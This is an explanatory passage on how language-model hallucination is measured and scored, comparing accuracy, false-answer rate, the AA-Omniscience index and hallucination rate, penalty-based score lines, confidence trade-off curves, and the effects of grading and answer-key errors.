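A model should abstain below a 50% chance of being right, hedge between 50% and about 83%, and answer plainly above that. The incentives work, but the benchmark's designers need a reliable way to recognise a hedge and must decide how much less to penalise a hedged wrong answer. The right penalty depends on whether readers take the hedge seriously, and the experiments on human readers gave mixed results.

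## Hallucination rates and trade-off curves

A benchmark that records abstentions sorts responses into right, wrong and unanswered. Researchers can combine the three counts in several ways, and which of two models appears to hallucinate more can depend on the method they choose.

### Two models on SimpleQA

In their *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues give SimpleQA results for two small OpenAI models. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of the questions correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and left 63.2% unanswered. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly, and left 2.6% unanswered. In the table, $R$ and $W$ are the shares of all questions answered correctly and incorrectly. The last column shows a hypothetical model that never answers.

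| Measure | Formula | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini | Never answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | $R$ | 16.0% | 20.6% | 0% |
| False-answer rate | $W$ | 20.8% | 76.8% | 0% |
| Accuracy among attempted questions | $R/(R+W)$ | 43.5% | 21.1% | undefined |
| F-score | $2R/(1+R+W)$ | 23.4% | 20.9% | 0% |
| AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | $W/(1-R)$ | 24.8% | 96.7% | 0% |
| AA-Omniscience index | $100\,(R-W)$ | −4.8 | −56.2 | 0 |

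o4-mini wins on accuracy and loses on everything else. Someone who looked only at accuracy would choose the model with more than three times as many false answers. An OpenAI blog post by Kalai and colleagues gives an earlier set of results, with 22% right and 26% wrong for gpt-5-thinking-mini, and 24% right and 75% wrong for o4-mini. All six measures rank the models the same way there.

The model that never answers has a better false-answer rate, hallucination rate and index than either real model, so these three numbers are not enough unless accuracy is reported too.

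Accuracy among attempted questions and the F-score come from SimpleQA. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, an ideal model gives as many correct answers and as few wrong ones as possible. Accuracy among attempted questions covers only part of that aim, since a model could score 100% by answering one easy question and declining the rest. The F-score would be close to zero for such a model because it is the harmonic mean of this measure and accuracy on all questions.

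But the F-score encourages guessing. With $N$ questions, $A$ attempts and $r$ right answers, it equals $2r/(N+A)$. One more attempt, with probability $p$ of being right, raises the expected score if

$$\frac{2(r+p)}{N+A+1} > \frac{2r}{N+A}, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad p > \frac{r}{N+A} = \frac{F}{2}.$$

GPT-5-mini could therefore raise its F-score above 23.4% by answering every question it had more than about a 12% chance of getting right.

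### How AA-Omniscience works

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis introduced the other two measures in *AA-Omniscience*. The benchmark had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and the sciences. An automated system built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and then revised or discarded unclear ones. For example, when a question about a contract law case could have had several answers, the system added a court and a year. Jackson and colleagues also tried the questions on models from many companies to make sure they were hard, so the results, like those from HLE, don't show how often a model is wrong on ordinary questions.

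Models answer from memory, without web search or other tools. The prompt asks for only the answer and tells the model that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong, but it doesn't state a penalty. A second model grades each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. If the official answer is 24.8, for instance, "25" is partly correct. With $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ as the numbers of responses in these four categories,

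$$\text{index} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}.$$

The index is the penalty score from the previous section with a penalty of 1. In the first results, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth. The model that declined most often still attempted 42% of the questions.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 with 3,000 questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, corrected ambiguous or wrong ones, and added new ones. Scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

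On the new version, Artificial Analysis gives Gemini 4 Carbon the highest index, 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy of any model, 68%. Subtracting its index from its accuracy gives a false-answer rate of 22%. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 69%, since it gave false answers to 22 of the 32 percentage points of questions it didn't answer correctly. Carbon has a hallucination rate of 11%, and solving $R - 0.11\,(1-R) = 0.54$, where $R$ is its accuracy, shows that it was right on about 59% of the questions and wrong on about 5%.

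### The effect of the denominator

Fable 5.1's hallucination rate of 69% means that, of the questions it failed to answer correctly, it answered 69% wrongly and either abstained or gave a partly correct answer on the rest. It does not mean that most of its answers were false, because the rate excludes the questions it answered correctly. The more a model knows, the fewer questions the rate covers.

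The hallucination rate here is the number of wrong answers divided by the total of wrong answers and declined questions. A model that gets 50 questions right and 20 wrong, and declines 30, has a rate of 20/50, or 40%. If a later version correctly answers 25 of the declined questions but still gives the same 20 wrong answers, its rate rises to 20/25, or 80%.

Two versions of Claude showed a similar pattern on the original questions. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that accuracy rose from 65.4% for Fable 5 to 67.2% for Fable 5.1, while the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. As a share of all questions, false answers rose only from 22.0% to 23.8%. Right answers rose by the same 1.8 percentage points, so the index did not change.

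A model that knows very little can still have a low hallucination rate. On the first version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard gave the lowest rate, 1%, to MiniCPM5-1B, a model with one billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). Artificial Analysis reported in May 2026 that the model declined the vast majority of questions and had an index of −1. Given both figures, it answered at most about 1% of the questions correctly. Other models of similar size guessed much more and scored between −70 and −89, so declining was sensible for a model with so little knowledge, although it was still almost useless as a source of facts.

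MiniCPM5-2B, a slightly larger model, makes a good comparison with Fable 5.1 because it answered some of the questions. Artificial Analysis reported in September 2026 that MiniCPM5-2B attempted 29% of the questions and got 8% right.

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | MiniCPM5-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 67% | 8% |
| False-answer rate | 24% | 20% |
| Hallucination rate | 73% | 22% |
| Share of attempted answers that were wrong | 25% | 70% |
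| Index | 43 | −12 |

The smaller model has less than a third of Fable 5.1's hallucination rate, yet 70% of the answers it gives are wrong. A user deciding whether to believe an answer needs the fourth row. The hallucination rate is more useful to a developer who wants to know what a model does when it lacks the right answer, but the comparison is imperfect because each model lacks the answers to different questions.

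This denominator can also lower a model's score on the company's overall Intelligence Index even when the model gets more questions right. Of the index's 100 points, 10 are for accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5 are for the hallucination rate subtracted from 1. With 68% right and 22% wrong, Fable 5.1 earns about 8.36 of these 15 points. If it correctly answered another 2% of the questions instead of declining them, it would earn only about 8.33. The difference is tiny, and the inputs are rounded, but a model shouldn't lose points for replacing abstentions with right answers.

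### Scores at every price of an error

Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future index could deduct half a point for a wrong answer instead of a full point. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, proposes publishing the score at a whole range of penalties, so that readers can look up the one that fits their own use. At penalty $L$, the score in percentage points is

$$S(L) = R - L\,W .$$

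| Penalty for a wrong answer | Worth answering above | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini | Never answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 16.0 | 20.6 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 20% | 10.8 | 1.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | −4.8 | −56.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 75% | −46.4 | −209.8 | 0 |

Each model's score, plotted against the penalty, is a straight line that starts at the model's accuracy and falls at a rate equal to its false-answer rate. The score at a penalty of 1 is the AA-Omniscience index. The line reaches zero at a penalty of $R/W$, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of $R/(R+W)$, the accuracy among attempted questions.

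The lines for the two OpenAI models cross at a penalty of about 0.08, so o4-mini is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about a twelfth as much harm as a right answer does good. GPT-5-mini is better from there up to a penalty of about 0.77, and above that neither is worth using. The lines for Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon cross at a penalty of roughly one half, with Fable 5.1 better at lower penalties and Gemini 4 Carbon better at higher ones.

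These penalties cover every scoring scheme that gives fixed points to right answers, abstentions and wrong answers, provided that a right answer earns more than an abstention and a wrong answer earns no more than one. As Ravikumar notes, only the resulting threshold affects the ranking. A scheme that awards 1, 0.75 and 0 points gives the same order as one that awards 1, 0 and −3, because

$$R + 0.75\,(1-R-W) = 0.75 + 0.25\,(R - 3W).$$

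Ravikumar also re-scored the eight models from the original SimpleQA paper. The table shows four of them, with their rank among the eight in brackets.

| Model | Accuracy | Score at penalty 1 | Score at penalty 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7% (1) | −5.4 (1) | −53.5 (5) |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% (2) | −22.6 (6) | −83.4 (6) |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7% (7) | −13.6 (4) | −32.9 (1) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% (8) | −14.5 (5) | −34.1 (2) |

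The two least accurate models rank first and second at a penalty of 2 because they left about three quarters of the questions unanswered. But all eight models score below zero at both penalties, so even the top-ranked model should have abstained more. Showing the zero line alongside the ranking makes this clear.

Ravikumar acknowledges that re-scoring can't show what the model could achieve by becoming more cautious. The model gave its answers before anyone chose the penalty, so the line shows only how its existing behaviour would score at each penalty.

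### Right answers kept and errors allowed

A trade-off curve shows how many right and false answers a model would give at different levels of caution. To draw one, researchers collect an answer and a confidence score for every question and sort the answers from most to least confident. They then go through the answers in that order, moving up the graph for each right answer and to the right for each false one. Each point on the curve shows how many right answers users would get if the developer tolerated a given number of false ones.

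Like AUROC, the trade-off curve depends only on the order of the confidences. If the axes show right and false answers as percentages of the model's own totals for each, the area under the curve is the AUROC.

Consider a model that answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. Its curve passes through these points.

| False answers allowed | Right answers kept |
|---|---|
| 5 | 25 |
| 10 | 38 |
| 20 | 50 |
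| 40 | 60 |

The developer releases an update that gives 10 false answers instead of 40. If the update also gives 38 right answers, it is on the old curve, and the developer could have had the same result by withholding the old model's less confident answers. If it gives 50 right answers, it is above the old curve, so it must be able to answer more questions correctly or be better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. False answers fall by three quarters in both cases, so that figure alone can't distinguish them.

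The filter that Terven and colleagues trained for Qwen3-14B is an example of the better case, measured on TriviaQA. Their figures imply that the old filter released false answers to about 4.6% of all questions and the new one to about 4.5%. Right answers rose from about 15% of all questions to 27%. Since the number of errors hardly changed, the gain can't have come from refusing more often.

It is harder to tell whether GPT-5-mini improved on o4-mini in this sense. If o4-mini withheld answers at random until its false-answer rate fell to 20.8%, it would keep 27% of its answers and be right on only 5.6% of all questions. GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0%, so its advantage is more than indiscriminate refusal. To match it by withholding uncertain answers, o4-mini would have to keep 78% of its right answers and 27% of its false ones. A confidence measure that divided its answers into just those two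 groups would have an AUROC of

$$\frac{1 + 0.78 - 0.27}{2} \approx 0.75,$$

which is well within the range that Yona and colleagues consider usual for factual questions. A suitable threshold might therefore have brought o4-mini to about the same point. The published totals can't settle the matter because they give only one point for each model.

Drawing full curves requires more data than SimpleQA or AA-Omniscience normally reports. A benchmark has to record a confidence for each answer and obtain a best guess for each question the model declined. Ravikumar recommends collecting confidence for each question and also reporting calibration, but warns that calibration figures are strictly comparable only between models that attempt the same share of questions. A model that answers only when it is confident can look better calibrated for that reason alone.

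Two models' curves can also cross, so that one keeps more right answers when users can tolerate almost no errors, and the other keeps more when they can tolerate many.

### Long answers

All these measures assume that a response is right, wrong or an abstention. But a biography or a legal memo can contain dozens of claims, some of them false, and Ravikumar leaves open how to score such texts.

One way to measure hallucination is to split the text into single claims and report the share that a reference source supports, as the FActScore method does. The result depends on the reference. In the experiment by Ramesh and colleagues, Wikipedia articles did not support 62.3% of GPT-J's claims, even without added noise, but a claim can be true without appearing in the relevant article. A model can also raise its share of supported claims by adding easy facts, without making fewer false claims.

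The alternative is to count responses that contain any false claim. This makes long answers look much worse. If each claim has a 2% chance of being false, independently of the others, a response with 20 claims has a 33% chance of containing at least one falsehood, and one with 50 claims has a 64% chance. Artificial Analysis uses a milder version of this rule in Harvey LAB-AA, a test of 120 legal tasks. Work that meets every other requirement still gets no credit if it contains a "material hallucination", so the judges must decide which false claims matter.

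### Grading errors and wrong answer keys

Even short answers can be hard to grade. Jackson and colleagues instructed their grading model to count "100.2 million" as correct when the official answer is "100 million", but "28.1 million" as only partly correct when the official answer is 28. Scores barely changed when they repeated the test ten times for some of the models, but repetition can't reveal mistakes that a grader makes every time.

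Where the grader draws the line between partly correct and incorrect answers has a large effect on an accurate model's hallucination rate. Judging from the September figures, the grader marked about 2.4% of Fable 5.1's responses as partly correct. If a stricter grader had marked those responses as incorrect, the hallucination rate would have risen from 72.6% to about 80%, but the index would have fallen by only 2.4 points.

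Penalties also increase the points a model loses to errors in the answer key. If a model answers correctly but the official answer is wrong, it loses the point it should have earned plus the penalty, or $1+L$ in total. If it had abstained, it would have lost only the one point. Ravikumar cites an audit by Gema and colleagues that found errors in 6.49% of MMLU questions on average, and in 57% of those on virology. HLE has had similar problems.

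If 6.49% of a test's official answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly has a measured accuracy of 93.5% and a false-answer rate of 6.5%. It scores 87 instead of 100 at a penalty of 1, and 35 at a penalty of 9. Its hallucination rate is 100%, because the denominator includes only the questions with wrong official answers.
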